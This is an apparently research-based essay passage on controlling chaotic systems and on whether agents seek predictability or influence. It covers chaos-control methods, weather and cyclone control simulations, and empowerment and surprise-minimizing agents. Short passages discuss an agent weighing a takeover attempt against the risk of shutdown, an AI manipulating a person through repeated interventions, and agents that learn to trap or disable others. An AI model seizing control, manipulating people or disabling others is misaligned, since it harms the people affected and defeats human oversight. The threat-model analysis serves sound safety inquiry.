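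Valuing the future more also raises the value of other durable investments, including ones that help an agent adapt. Suppose a farmer can spend $500,000 on irrigation, which saves $10,000 a year, or $50,000 on better forecasts and more flexible contracts, which save $8,000 a year, and that having either makes the other useless. At a yearly γ of 0.9, irrigation's savings are worth only $90,000, so the farmer should adapt. At 0.99, after costs, irrigation is worth $490,000 and adapting is worth $742,000. Irrigation becomes the better choice only when γ exceeds about 0.996, a horizon of roughly 226 years. If adapting saved as much per year as irrigation, irrigation would never be the better choice, however long the horizon. In Millner and Heyen's model, an agent can adapt to a jump within a few steps.

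Trying to take control may also risk losing everything. Suppose an agent now gets 1 per period and could get 1.25 by seizing control of its surroundings, but people will shut it down permanently if the attempt fails. The attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of success, because the agent is risking 1 per period to gain 0.25. Both the gain and the loss last forever, so a higher γ makes the agent care more about both by the same factor, and the threshold stays at 80%.

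## Can chaotic systems be controlled, and at what cost?

Whether an agent should control a system depends on how much effort it takes, and for a chaotic system that effort varies greatly with the method. Hübler and Pines's simulated agent had to push by half the width of the system's range at every step. Other methods need pushes that shrink almost to nothing, but they also need good sensors, quick reactions and physical access to the system.

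People often credit the mathematician John von Neumann with the idea of controlling what one cannot predict, and quote him as saying "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." According to Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*, this wording comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson's book *Infinite in All Directions*. Dyson was recalling a talk about computers and the weather that von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950, so the words are Dyson's description, not a direct quotation.

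Von Neumann himself was more wary, warning of "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined" (quoted in Fleming 2009, *Climate Engineering is Untested and Dangerous*). AIP's *Climate Modification Schemes* explains that the main difficulty in changing the climate was predicting how the atmosphere would respond, which is why scientists like von Neumann wanted computer models. Control therefore still requires some forecasting. A single small push to a chaotic system usually replaces one unpredictable future with another. To do better, a controller has to predict what each push will do, at least until it can make the next one.

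### Holding a system on an orbit it already has

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how a series of small pushes can make a chaotic system regular. Such a system typically has infinitely many periodic orbits, which are cycles that it would repeat forever if it were exactly on one of them. These orbits are unstable, so the slightest error drives the system away, much as a pencil balanced on its point falls over. But the system keeps passing close to them as it wanders, and a controller can wait for one of these visits and then hold it there. The method works as follows:

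1. Record the system's behavior and find some of its shorter periodic orbits. This doesn't require the system's equations, because a long series of measurements of one variable is enough.
2. Choose the orbit on which the system performs best.
3. Use the same data to estimate how errors near that orbit grow or shrink, and how far the orbit moves when someone slightly changes an adjustable setting.
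4. Leave the system alone until it comes close to the orbit.
5. Change the setting just enough that the system's next pass puts it on a path that leads back to the orbit. Measure again at each pass and correct any new error.

*Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) applies this to the logistic map, the same equation that Hübler and Pines used, with p set to 3.9. The map then has an orbit with only one point. If y is exactly 2.9/3.9, or about 0.744, it stays there. Near that point an error changes sign and grows by a factor of 1.9 at each step. To cancel it, the controller changes p for one step by

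Δp ≈ 10(y − 0.744)

Suppose y is 0.01 too high. If p stayed at 3.9, the next value would be about 0.019 too low. If the controller raises p to just under 4, the next value is about 0.0009 too low, and the next correction can be less than a tenth the size of this one. The corrections soon become negligible if there is no noise, but otherwise they stay roughly proportional to the noise.

A controller that can make only small changes has to wait longer to begin. If it can change p by at most 0.1, it can act only when y is within about 0.01 of the target. If y visited every part of its range equally often, the average wait would be about 44 steps. Reducing the maximum change in p to 0.01 would increase the average wait to about 440 steps.

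The wait can grow faster than this in systems with more variables. Ott and colleagues tested their method on the Hénon map, a standard chaotic system with two variables. Their formula implies that making the largest allowed change ten times smaller makes the average wait about fifteen times longer. When they added noise, it occasionally knocked the system off its orbit, and the system then wandered chaotically until it happened to come close enough for the controller to steer it back. Within the year, experimenters made the method work on a physical system and could switch that system between two orbits at will.

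Ott and colleagues point out that chaos can help a controller. If a system has a single stable cycle, small changes to its settings alter the cycle only slightly. A chaotic system has many orbits, and small changes can hold it on any of them.

However, the method cannot create orbits that the system doesn't have. At p = 3.9, holding y at 0.744 takes almost no effort, but holding it at 0.5 takes a push of −0.475 at every step. An agent that wants only predictability can choose the orbit that takes the least effort to maintain, while one that wants a particular outcome may need far more.

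The physicist Kęstutis Pyragas proposed a method that requires less knowledge of the orbit. The controller compares the system's present state with its state one period earlier, and pushes in proportion to the difference:

F(t) = K[y(t − T) − y(t)]

Here T is the period of the desired orbit and K is the strength of the feedback. Once the system is on the orbit, the two states are the same and the push disappears. The method requires the orbit's period but not its location. *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos* notes that the method works only over a limited range of the system's settings, and eventually fails as the system becomes more chaotic. A later version that also uses still earlier states widens that range.

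### How much information a controller needs

Even a very small push has to be the right one, and choosing it takes information. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum. Suppose a controller knows that a variable lies somewhere in an interval of length L, and that errors grow by a factor of a at each step. After one step the interval is aL long. A message of R bits can distinguish 2ᴿ cases, so it can narrow the interval to aL/2ᴿ. The uncertainty keeps growing unless R is at least log₂a. If several variables are unstable, the requirements add up:

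R > log₂|a₁| + log₂|a₂| + …

The sum includes only the growth factors larger than 1, because errors in the other directions don't grow. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Kawan and Yüksel, 2019) traces the earliest versions of the formula to Wong and Brockett and to Baillieul, and lists later ones for systems with noise. The formula is exact for linear systems, in which growth factors are the same everywhere. For other systems, including chaotic ones, it gives the rate needed to stabilize an equilibrium point, using the growth factors close to that point, but not the rate needed to keep the system inside a wider region.

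In Heninger's pinball example, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so a controller needs at least log₂5 (about 2.3) bits of information per bounce. A forecast loses information at the same rate. Over 12 bounces this comes to about 28 bits, and over a thousand bounces to about 2,300.

A forecaster and a controller therefore need about the same amount of information, but the forecaster needs all of it at the start. To predict the ball's position after a thousand bounces, the forecaster would have to know its starting position about 10⁶⁹⁹ times more precisely than the predicted position, which is physically impossible. The controller can collect 2.3 bits after each bounce with an ordinary camera.

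The connection between the sensor and the controller also has to be reliable. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* extends the theorem to noisy connections and finds that each unstable direction requires its own reliable stream of messages. A system with a thousand directions in which errors double at each step needs at least a thousand bits per step. A modern network can easily send that much, so making the measurements is usually harder.

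Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a related limit. They measure uncertainty by entropy, the average number of bits it would take to specify the system's state. If a controller can remove at most ΔH_open bits of entropy without looking at the system, then one that looks first can remove at most

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

where I is the number of bits its measurement provides about the state. Each bit of information therefore removes at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

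For example, suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can only flip it or leave it alone. If the controller doesn't look, the switch is still equally likely to be on or off afterward. If it looks, it gains one bit of information and can make sure the switch ends up off, which removes one bit of uncertainty. A controller that could force the switch off from either position wouldn't need to look at all. Hübler and Pines's agent could control its environment without measuring it for a similar reason, since the logistic map itself brings nearby states together around 0.5. Friction and insulation have the same effect on many everyday objects.

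The method of Ott and colleagues usually has no such help. If the system remains chaotic under every available push, then pushing it without measuring it lets the uncertainty about its state grow. Touchette and Lloyd show that the number of bits the controller gathers per step must be at least the smallest Lyapunov exponent it can choose, measured in bits. If that exponent is one bit, keeping the system within an interval of 0.01 requires measuring it to within 0.005 at every step. Their simulations confirmed that the actual requirement is higher, because the controller cannot use the best setting everywhere.

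The entropy that a controller removes has to reappear somewhere else, but the theoretical minimum energy this requires is tiny, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. Real controllers use far more energy because of their sensors, computers and motors. Touchette and Lloyd also note that control requires more than limiting entropy.

### Controlling simulated weather

These results come from systems with a few variables, whereas the weather, which von Neumann wanted to control, has far more. People tried to control the weather before anyone had a theory of controlling chaos. In 1961 an aircraft carrying eight canisters of silver iodide flew into Tropical Cyclone Esther to seed its clouds. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, recount that the flight led to Project STORMFURY, which ran until 1981 without establishing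 that seeding weakens storms.

Many later studies simulated a storm twice, once with an intervention and once without, and treated the second run as the truth. Sawada and colleagues object that this assumes unlimited foresight, because the runs can last longer than anyone could forecast a real storm. In 2022 Miyoshi and Sun introduced the control simulation experiment to remove this advantage. One run of a model represents nature, and the controller can estimate its state only from noisy measurements and its own forecasts. The controller then makes many slightly different forecasts, selects the best and the worst, and uses the difference between them to design a small push to the simulated nature.

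Miyoshi and Sun tried this on the Lorenz-63 model, which has three variables and follows a path shaped like a butterfly's two wings, switching between them at irregular times. They aimed to keep it in one wing. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) repeated the experiment with forecasts of 10 to 300 time steps. Miyoshi and Sun's method worked only with an artificially wide spread of forecasts, probably because it needs some forecasts that switch wings and some that don't. An alternative method, which treats the goal as if it were another measurement, did not need the wider spread. The path can stay irregular within the chosen wing, so someone controlling the system can predict which wing it will be in next month without being able to predict where in the wing it will be.

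Sawada (2024), in *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method*, controlled a Lorenz-96 model with 40 variables arranged in a ring. The controller measured half of them, with noise, at intervals equivalent to about six hours of real weather. It acted only when its average forecast for the next day had at least one variable above 12, a level that roughly one value in a thousand exceeds. Small, local and occasional pushes were enough to reduce these extremes. Sawada also tested a rule that discards the smallest pushes, because no real device could deliver them accurately.

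A controller can also preserve chaos. *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026) used machine learning to control an eight-variable Lorenz-96 model after its driving force changed. The controller brought the model close to its original behavior, which was mildly chaotic. An agent could in principle protect a familiar climate this way and still be unable to forecast next month's weather.

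In *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model*, Liu, Huang and Lall (2025) added seasons and noise to the Lorenz-84 model, which has one variable for the strength of the jet stream and two for large eddies. They identified nine typical patterns of behavior in a long run without control, and one of these accounted for more than 90% of the most extreme states. Their controller acted only when it forecast a high probability of the model entering that pattern. It intervened in about 50 of 2,000 time steps (2.5%) and substantially reduced the extremes.

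All of these models differ greatly from the real atmosphere. The controller in the Lorenz-84 experiment could change the strength of the jet stream directly, which no device can do. Liu and colleagues suggest that cloud seeding might one day have a similar effect, but they acknowledge that their model leaves out the physics of any real intervention. They also consider it computationally impractical to search for the best push in a full model of the atmosphere.

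The cyclone simulation by Sawada and colleagues is much more realistic. It models one idealized storm in an area 2,000 km square, with grid points 5 km apart and 50 vertical levels. Every hour for three days, the controller made a one-hour forecast and removed water vapor from the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the storm's eye. The goal was to raise the storm's minimum pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals, which would weaken it. Six versions of the experiment differed in how narrowly they confined the intervention to the most promising places, and all but the narrowest weakened the storm.

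The most effective places were about 250 km from the center. An earlier study had found that weakening a cyclone by cooling the ocean would require treating about 100,000 km². Sawada and colleagues think less than 1,000 km² at a time could be enough if the location keeps changing.

Even so, the controller had to remove about half a gram of water vapor from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 meters, or roughly 300,000 tonnes of water over 1,000 km². Removing that much corresponds to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25–50%. Chemical films on the water have reduced evaporation by up to half under ideal conditions, but nobody knows how well they would work on a stormy ocean or how else they would affect it.

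The controller also had unusually good information. It measured wind, humidity and temperature at every second grid point in each direction, or about three million readings an hour. The same model produced both the forecasts and the simulated nature, so the forecasts had no model error. Sawada and colleagues tested a single storm and leave the success rate to later work. They say their aim was to offer a way of searching for useful interventions, not to show that cyclones are controllable.

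### What the controller has to pay for

The controller needs to stay in contact with the system. If it holds the pinball to within a tenth of a millimeter and then loses contact, the error grows to 1.25 cm in three bounces and more than 6 cm in four, and the ball misses its target. The formula for the predictability limit also gives the longest interruption a controller can recover from, if the initial error is the error when contact ends and the tolerable error is the largest one it can still correct. A sensor a thousand times more precise would extend that interruption by only about four bounces. After a longer interruption, a controller that can make only small pushes has to wait until the system returns by chance to a state it can correct.

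Controlling a chaotic system also requires actuators, devices that can push the system, and they have to be able to push it in a useful direction. Someone who can speed up or slow down the pinball but cannot move it sideways cannot correct a sideways error.

Corrections also have to be strong enough. In the model from the previous section, where deviations grow by a factor of a at each step, a controller whose strongest push is U can recover only from deviations smaller than U/(a − 1). That limit is 10U if deviations grow by 10% per step, but only U/4 if they grow fivefold, as in pinball. Deviations grow less between corrections when the controller reacts faster, so a faster controller can use weaker actuators.

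A good model takes fewer resources than one might expect, because it has to be accurate only near the chosen orbit and only until the next correction. The cyclone controller used one-hour forecasts to manage a storm for three days. But the orbit can move if conditions change, and the model then has to be updated.

Some goals require less control than others. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies ideas like Touchette and Lloyd's to a simulated turbulent flow along a wall. The controller reduces drag by acting only at the wall, without having to direct every eddy.

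### Can a small push steer the world?

If small causes have large effects, a very intelligent agent might be able to direct chaotic systems with very little force. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argued that chaotic systems could equally well be called "steerable systems". With precise enough measurements and an accurate enough model, an agent with even a tiny influence on such a system could control it as far into the future as it liked.

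This is roughly what Ott and colleagues' method achieves, but it requires the agent to keep measuring and pushing. An agent that can push only once has to get that push exactly right. In the pinball example, a shift the width of an atom moves the ball by more than two centimeters after 12 bounces. To use that sensitivity to steer the ball, an agent would need to know the ball's position to within about an atom's width. Otherwise, it could change the ball's path but couldn't predict where the ball would go. As another commenter put it, an agent cannot control anything beyond its ability to predict.

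A further objection is that someone else may be controlling the system too. One commenter argued that other controllers with faster feedback could use much less intelligence to cancel a clever intervention, unless the intervention disabled them. Suppose a rival can move the pinball by up to a centimeter after every bounce. A shift of one millimeter grows to five millimeters by the next bounce, and the rival reverses it. To get past the rival, the first push has to be larger than two millimeters, so that it grows to more than a centimeter by the next bounce.

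An error grows fivefold before the rival reacts, so chaos multiplies the agent's strength by only five. In general the factor is e^(λτ), where τ is the rival's reaction time. A push to a cyclone could keep growing for days because nobody currently corrects its path, but a push to a market may last only until other traders notice it.

A defender may be able to prevent an outcome it wants to avoid even if it is weaker than the attacker, as long as the attacker's disturbances stay within certain limits. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) describes a controller that only has to keep a Lorenz system from settling into an unwanted state. It succeeded with corrections of at most 0.055 against disturbances as large as 0.080. The controller doesn't have to keep the system on one particular path, so after each disturbance it can move the system to the nearest safe state instead of undoing the whole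 disturbance.

The attacker also has to stay in contact. A commenter suggested that if an AI needed repeated interventions to keep influencing someone, a nature retreat might be enough to clear that person's mind. An attacker could avoid this problem by leaving behind something that keeps making corrections, such as a copy of itself, but that would be installing a second controller, not steering with a small push.

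### Reach matters more than intelligence

A capable agent could stabilize many small chaotic devices, since people already do so without much computing power. These devices have few unstable directions, and sensors and motors can easily respond fast enough to correct them. Factories and power grids are larger, but their operators have already installed sensors and controls. An AI system with access to those controls would need little new equipment, although it might have to compete with the operators.

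The weather is much harder to control. An agent that wanted to manage cyclones the way Sawada and colleagues' controller did would need dense measurements across four million square kilometers and equipment that could remove hundreds of thousands of tonnes of water vapor from places that change by the hour. A more intelligent agent could find better places to intervene and so remove less water, but it would still need the measurements and equipment. People and markets take less physical force to influence, but they are harder to control for a different reason: they include many other agents that notice interference and respond to it.

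An agent that wants to make a large chaotic system predictable would therefore first have to acquire extensive physical reach. It can often avoid this by enclosing the small part of the world it cares about. For example, the lowest 500 meters of air above 1,000 km² of ocean has about 250 million times the volume of a 2,000-cubic-meter wedding hall.

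## Do such agents want predictability or influence?

With a thermostat in the hall, the wedding couple can choose the temperature and know in advance what it will be. If the heating were stuck at 20 °C, they would still know the temperature but couldn't choose it. Control usually brings both predictability and influence, but an agent that wanted predictability would often treat the same surroundings differently from one that wanted influence. Researchers have built simple agents of both kinds.

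### Measuring influence

Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about a later state of the world. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, explain that it is meant to capture what people gain from money, leadership and good health alike, which is control over their environment. POWER averages the value of a state over many possible goals, but empowerment involves no goals at all. It treats the world as a communication channel, with the agent's actions A as the message and the later state S as what arrives:

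empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

H is entropy, measured in bits. H(S) measures how varied the later states are, and H(S | A) measures how uncertain the state remains to someone who knows the agent's action. The maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions. Empowerment measures how much influence the agent could have, whether or not it uses it.

Suppose an agent has four actions, and compare four worlds:

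| World | H(S) | H(S \| A) | Empowerment | Least uncertainty the agent can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each action has its own outcome | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits | 0 |
| Every action has the same outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of four outcomes occurs at random, whatever the agent does | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Each action has its own outcome 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time | 2 bits | 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits | 1.36 bits |

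An agent that wanted only predictability would value the first two worlds equally, since in the first it could repeat one action forever. The second and third worlds would be equally bad for an agent that wanted only empowerment. Both agents would prefer the first world to the fourth. An agent that wants influence therefore has reason to make the result of each action reliable, but not to make every action have the same result.

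An agent can gain influence by measuring the world as well as by changing it. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that can move up, down, left or right on an endless grid. It has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows where it is, but zero if it has no idea, because it then cannot tell where any move will take it.

### Rebuilding a world of blocks

Salge and colleagues put such agents in a simulated world inspired by the game Minecraft. An agent could walk in four directions, pick up or place a block on any of its six sides, destroy a block it was carrying, or wait. Nothing happened by chance, so empowerment was the logarithm of the number of different places the agent could reach. There are about 15 quadrillion possible sequences of 15 actions, so the program tried 1,000 random sequences and counted the different places they ended. At each turn the agent took the action that led to the highest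 count.

In the first experiment, the agents had 1,000 turns in a space three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the bottom five layers. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the earth to build staircases. A flying agent cleared a shaft down the middle and destroyed the earth, which was only in its way. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it could never have climbed out of a hole. Part of its empowerment still came from the places below it that it could have reached by digging.

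Later experiments added lava, which killed any agent next to it. The agents avoided death even though there was no penalty for dying, because a dead agent cannot go anywhere and so has zero empowerment. When a stream of lava cut them off from most of the world, they typically bridged it within 50 turns. When lava spread from a far corner, some agents built a small island, others dug a cave and sealed it, and others stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 runs.

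The agents built the dam because the lava would have taken away places they could go. The dam also made the world calmer, but they cannot have built it for predictability, since they had an exact model of the world, including how the lava would spread, and could already predict everything except their own choices. In a noisier world, the two motives would overlap more. Salge and colleagues note that unpredictable agents act as a source of noise and lower the empowerment of others that interact with them. Those others would then have a reason to avoid the unpredictable agents or make them more predictable.

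### Holding a pendulum where it is most sensitive

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, connect empowerment with chaos. They assume that the agent's pushes are weak, so that the effect on later states is roughly proportional to the push. Empowerment, in nats, is then the largest value of

½ [ln(1 + ρ₁σ₁) + ln(1 + ρ₂σ₂) + …]

that the agent can achieve by dividing its limited power among different directions. Here σ is the power it puts into a direction, and ρ is how strongly the system amplifies a push in that direction. Over long periods, Lyapunov exponents describe this amplification. Tiomkin and colleagues define a version of them that covers only the directions the agent can push. Chaos in those directions raises empowerment, because a small push can select among very different futures. Chaos in other directions gives the agent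 no such choice.

They tested this on a simulated pendulum that started out hanging straight down, with a motor too weak to lift it in one go. The agent knew the equations of motion and received no reward for getting the pendulum upright. At each moment it chose the torque that most increased its empowerment, measured half a second ahead. The agent swung the pendulum back and forth for about 13 seconds until it reached the top, then held it there with torques far below the motor's maximum. The same method balanced a double pendulum, which can be chaotic, using a motor only at the joint between its two parts. It also balanced a pole on a cart by pushing only the cart.

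A small push makes the most difference to a pendulum at the top, because gravity adds to the motion there and opposes it near the bottom. In half a second, a slight push at the top moves a one-meter pendulum about 2.3 times as far as the same push at the bottom.

An agent that wanted only predictability would have left the pendulum hanging, where it would have stayed without any effort. At the top, the pendulum's position is predictable only as long as the agent keeps correcting it. If the agent stopped, a tiny disturbance would determine which way the pendulum fell.

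### How far ahead influence reaches

These experiments all used a half-second horizon. In an earlier paper, *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017) calculated empowerment from 0 to 10 seconds ahead in three linear systems where the effects of a push fade. Empowerment began near zero and rose to a peak, which came sooner in systems where the effects faded faster. They also found that, with a perfect sensor, empowerment stays finite as the horizon becomes infinite, even in unstable systems, where the effects of a push keep growing.

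The earlier model in which deviations grow by 10% per step shows why. If the agent's pushes are typically as large as the random disturbances, its empowerment is 0.5 bits one step ahead, 1.7 bits ten steps ahead and 2.2 bits fifty steps ahead, but it never exceeds 2.3 bits. It levels off because the system amplifies early disturbances as much as early pushes. By this measure, an agent that looks a thousand steps ahead has hardly more influence than one that looks fifty ahead.

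However, these calculations assume that the agent chooses its whole sequence of pushes in advance. An agent with feedback control could cancel most of the disturbances as they occurred, and so have much more influence over where the system ended up.

### Agents that avoid surprise

Surprise minimization is close to the opposite objective. The agent in *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) keeps a model p of the states it has seen so far in an episode, and its reward for a new state s is ln p(s). A state to which the model assigns a 50% chance earns −0.7, and a state with a 1% chance earns −4.6. The agent can improve its score by returning to familiar states, or by moving somewhere that will soon become familiar and then stay the same. *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020) gives the example of building a house. The inside is unfamiliar at first, but afterward the agent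 no longer has to deal with changing weather.

Berseth and colleagues trained these agents on a small version of Tetris, on scenes from Doom in which enemies throw fireballs, and on simulated humanoid robots that had to avoid falling. They compared the results with those of agents that seek novelty and "oracle" agents trained on the real objective of each task. The surprise-minimizing agent got no points for clearing rows in Tetris, but clearing them kept the board looking familiar. It learned to play almost perfectly, without dying, and matched the oracle. As training went on, the novelty seekers made more varied patterns of blocks and played worse. At the edge of a cliff, the surprise-minimizing robot braced itself against the ground, while the novelty-seeking ones jumped off.

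The researchers also estimated the entropy of the states that each kind of agent visited:

| Environment | Random actions | Novelty seeking | Surprise minimizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| Doom, *TakeCover* | −5.9 | −4.7 | −13.2 |
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | 19.9 | 19.6 | −23.4 |
| *Space Invaders* | 206.5 | 208.4 | 196.3 |
| *River Raid* | 269.1 | 264.4 | 274.9 |

The figures can be compared only within a row, and entropy can be negative for quantities that vary continuously. Surprise minimization lowered entropy in the first three environments, where blocks and fireballs keep arriving whatever the agent does, and in *Space Invaders*. In *River Raid*, the agent did slightly worse at minimizing surprise than random actions did.

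In one experiment, the agent had to accept more surprise now to have less later. Enemies chased it through a haunted house, and it could escape to a safe room only by finding doors that moved between episodes. With an added bonus for exploring, it learned to search for them. Berseth and colleagues did not vary the discount factor, γ, but it would matter. Suppose the search takes 20 steps and adds one unit of surprise at each, and the safe room then saves one unit per step forever. The search is worthwhile only if γ²⁰ is more than one-half, which requires a γ above about 0.966, or a time horizon, 1/(1 − γ), above about 29 steps.

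Unlike the empowered agents, the surprise-minimizing agents in the Doom scenes tried to die as quickly as possible, because a new episode returned them to a familiar starting point. The researchers therefore had to make them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the researchers had to keep the episode going after a loss, because otherwise the agent would quickly stack its pieces in a single tower and lose. Whether an agent that wants predictability also wants to survive thus depends on what it expects to observe after it dies.

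### The dark room

If an agent only wants to avoid surprise, it could find a dark, empty room and stay there. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tests this objection in a simulated world with an empty room and a busy room of moving particles, which the agent could stop permanently by tagging them. The agent saw only a small area around itself, which in the larger version was a 5-by-5 patch of a 15-by-15 world with five particles. An agent trained with Berseth and colleagues' method often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving.

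Berseth and colleagues answer that real environments seldom contain a dark room that stays dark. Weather, other agents and decay surprise even an agent that does nothing, so it has to work to keep things stable. This answer is good for Tetris, where the agent cannot leave the board, but less convincing where an agent can shut itself away from these disturbances.

Rhinehart and colleagues changed the objective instead. Their agent learns a model of the world that includes things it cannot currently see, and its reward is

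−KL(current belief ‖ average of its beliefs so far in the episode)

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Hiding no longer helps much, because the agent still knows that the particles are moving and becomes less sure where they are. It does best by finding them and stopping them, and the trained agent did so. A separate exploring program gathered experience for the model, since an agent that has never discovered the particles has no reason to stop them.

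They also tried the method in two three-dimensional worlds. In one, the agent learned to freeze a bouncing box. In the other, it stood in an arena, turning and shooting monsters as they approached. An agent that wanted only to gain information found the moving objects and watched them without interfering. An agent that used an estimate of empowerment did not learn to control them either, but this is a weak test of empowerment because the program had to estimate it from a single image. All the agents had a discount factor of 0.99, so the experiments cannot show whether patience matters.

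Stopping a particle can even reduce an agent's influence. Suppose the agent can stop a particle in any of 16 places. Before it does, it has 4 bits of influence over where the particle ends up. Afterward it has none, because the tag is permanent.

Predictability also doesn't require stillness. If a particle moves through four places in a fixed order, an agent that knows the order is never surprised, but the particle's position over time still has 2 bits of entropy. Rhinehart and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded only for being certain will not resist predictable changes, whereas their own agent will. The first kind of agent is a better model of one that needs reliable forecasts for its plans, such as a farmer who needs to know when spring will come but has no reason to stop the seasons.

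A third answer comes from active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to make its observations fit a built-in model of how things should be for it. An animal whose model includes regular meals will find a dark room more surprising as it gets hungrier, so it will leave the room to eat. This answer works only because the built-in model now contains a goal, which is to eat regularly.

An agent with goals in the outside world seldom has reason to retreat to a dark room. A stamp collector who closes their eyes will see fewer surprises, but will also collect fewer stamps. An agent that needs predictability as a means will want it only for the things its plans depend on. If those things fit inside a room, as they can for a wedding party, then shutting out the rest of the world is a sensible and easy solution.

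### Calming chaos or keeping it in hand

An agent that wants predictability would treat a chaotic system differently from one that wants influence. In the logistic map at p = 4, for example, Hübler and Pines's method can hold y at 0.5, where the map shrinks small deviations, which suits an agent that wants predictability. An agent that wants influence would do better near 0.75, where the map doubles small deviations. A push of 0.01 there becomes a difference of about 0.02 after one step and 0.04 after two, so the agent can move the system a long way with little force. Without noise, y would also stay at 0.75 once it was exactly there, so the agent would need to correct only the noise to hold it in place.

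Similarly, a pinball player who wanted only predictability would hold the ball still on a flipper. A player who wanted influence and could nudge the ball after every bounce would keep it among the disks, where a slight nudge can determine which disk it hits next.

This difference disappears when the agent cannot influence the system. A storm that nobody can steer only adds noise, which reduces both predictability and empowerment, so both kinds of agent would have a reason to build a shelter. A capable agent's choice between calming a chaotic system and keeping it sensitive therefore depends partly on whether it has the sensors and actuators to use that sensitivity.

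Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that these objectives are closer than they look. On this account, empowerment, active inference and a third objective, maximum occupancy, all keep an agent's possibilities varied within some constraint. An agent that maximizes occupancy tries to visit as many different combinations of actions and states as it can. Its reward at each step is

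α H(action | state) + β H(next state | state, action)

with a discount factor γ on later steps. The first entropy measures how varied its actions are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. If β is positive, the agent seeks out results it cannot predict. If β is negative, it avoids them while still varying its actions, which is close to maximizing empowerment. The published experiments that Kiefer discusses mostly set β to zero, so they say little about which of these agents would be more capable.

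Kiefer also addresses the apparent conflict between active inference, which favors expected observations, and empowerment, which favors varied ones. He answers that the agent's built-in model stays fixed while it plans, so the agent can keep many plans open as long as it can predict the result of each. This shows that one agent can consistently have both motives, but not that the motives lead to the same behavior. The agent still has to choose between leaving the pendulum hanging and balancing it.

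A long time horizon does not settle that choice. Suppose an occupancy-maximizing agent with β = 0 can either use all its actions freely for the next 20 steps and then die, or survive by limiting itself to a single action for those steps. It should accept the limit only if γ²⁰ is more than one-half, the same threshold as for the agent searching the haunted house. Patience makes each agent more willing to sacrifice now for what it wants later, whether that is calm or variety.

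This example assumes that variety ends at death. Kiefer objects that a real agent's body would decay, which increases its physical entropy. An agent that valued entropy wherever it occurred should find death attractive, so the objective favors survival only if it distinguishes the agent from its environment.

### Agents with other goals

In all of these experiments, the designers chose predictability, influence or variety as the objective. The results show that such objectives can lead an agent to build, trap and stabilize things, but not that an agent rewarded for something else would adopt the same objectives as a means to that reward. No study here trained agents on a range of unrelated tasks with different discount factors and then measured how predictable their surroundings became.

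Some experiments come closer by combining surprise minimization with an ordinary task. Berseth and colleagues found that adding a reward for minimizing surprise to the task's own reward sped up learning in Tetris, in Doom and in teaching a robot to walk. They expected this to help when success also means avoiding unpredictable events such as falls, but expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games. So predictability is useful for some goals, but the evidence that it is useful for almost all goals is weak.

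Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, added the same kind of reward to a program that set energy prices for simulated office workers. With the right weight on surprise, the program learned in about half the time, but with twice that weight it settled on a worse policy. The version rewarded only for cutting costs also made the workers' energy use steadier, although more slowly. This is the closest result here to an agent making its surroundings predictable while pursuing another goal. But any program that settles on a fixed pricing policy will tend to produce steadier behavior, so the steadiness may have been a side effect that didn't help cut costs.

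Rhinehart and colleagues, who designed agents to seek stability, warn that these agents would probably learn to trap or disable one another if several were put in one place. An agent near living things might learn to trap or destroy them, unless it judged that cooperating would reduce its uncertainty more.

For an agent with a goal of its own, the choice between predictability and influence depends on how much it knows about what it will need. If the wedding couple are sure that 20 °C is best, a hall stuck at 20 °C is as good as one with a thermostat. Suppose instead that the best temperature is equally likely to be 18 °C or 22 °C, depending on who comes, and that the couple lose half the square of any error, as in Millner and Heyen's model. They then lose 2 units in the stuck hall and nothing in a hall with a thermostat they can set on the day. The further ahead an agent looks, the more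 its needs are likely to change unpredictably, and the more it gains from being able to change its surroundings instead of merely knowing what they will be.

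## Do trained AI systems make people and surroundings more predictable?

Designers reward some trained systems for predicting what happens, which gives them an objective close to that of the surprise-minimizing agents. Even without a body or tools, such a system can affect the events it forecasts, because people read its forecasts and act on them. It might do so in ways that make those events easier to predict.

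### Forecasters that affect what they forecast

Designers often grade forecasts with the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The loss is the negative of this score. A forecaster that believes an event has a 70% chance expects to lose 0.61 nats if it reports 70% and 0.76 if it reports 90%. Scoring rules like this one, under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting what it believes, are called "proper". Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers minimize this loss when they train language models.

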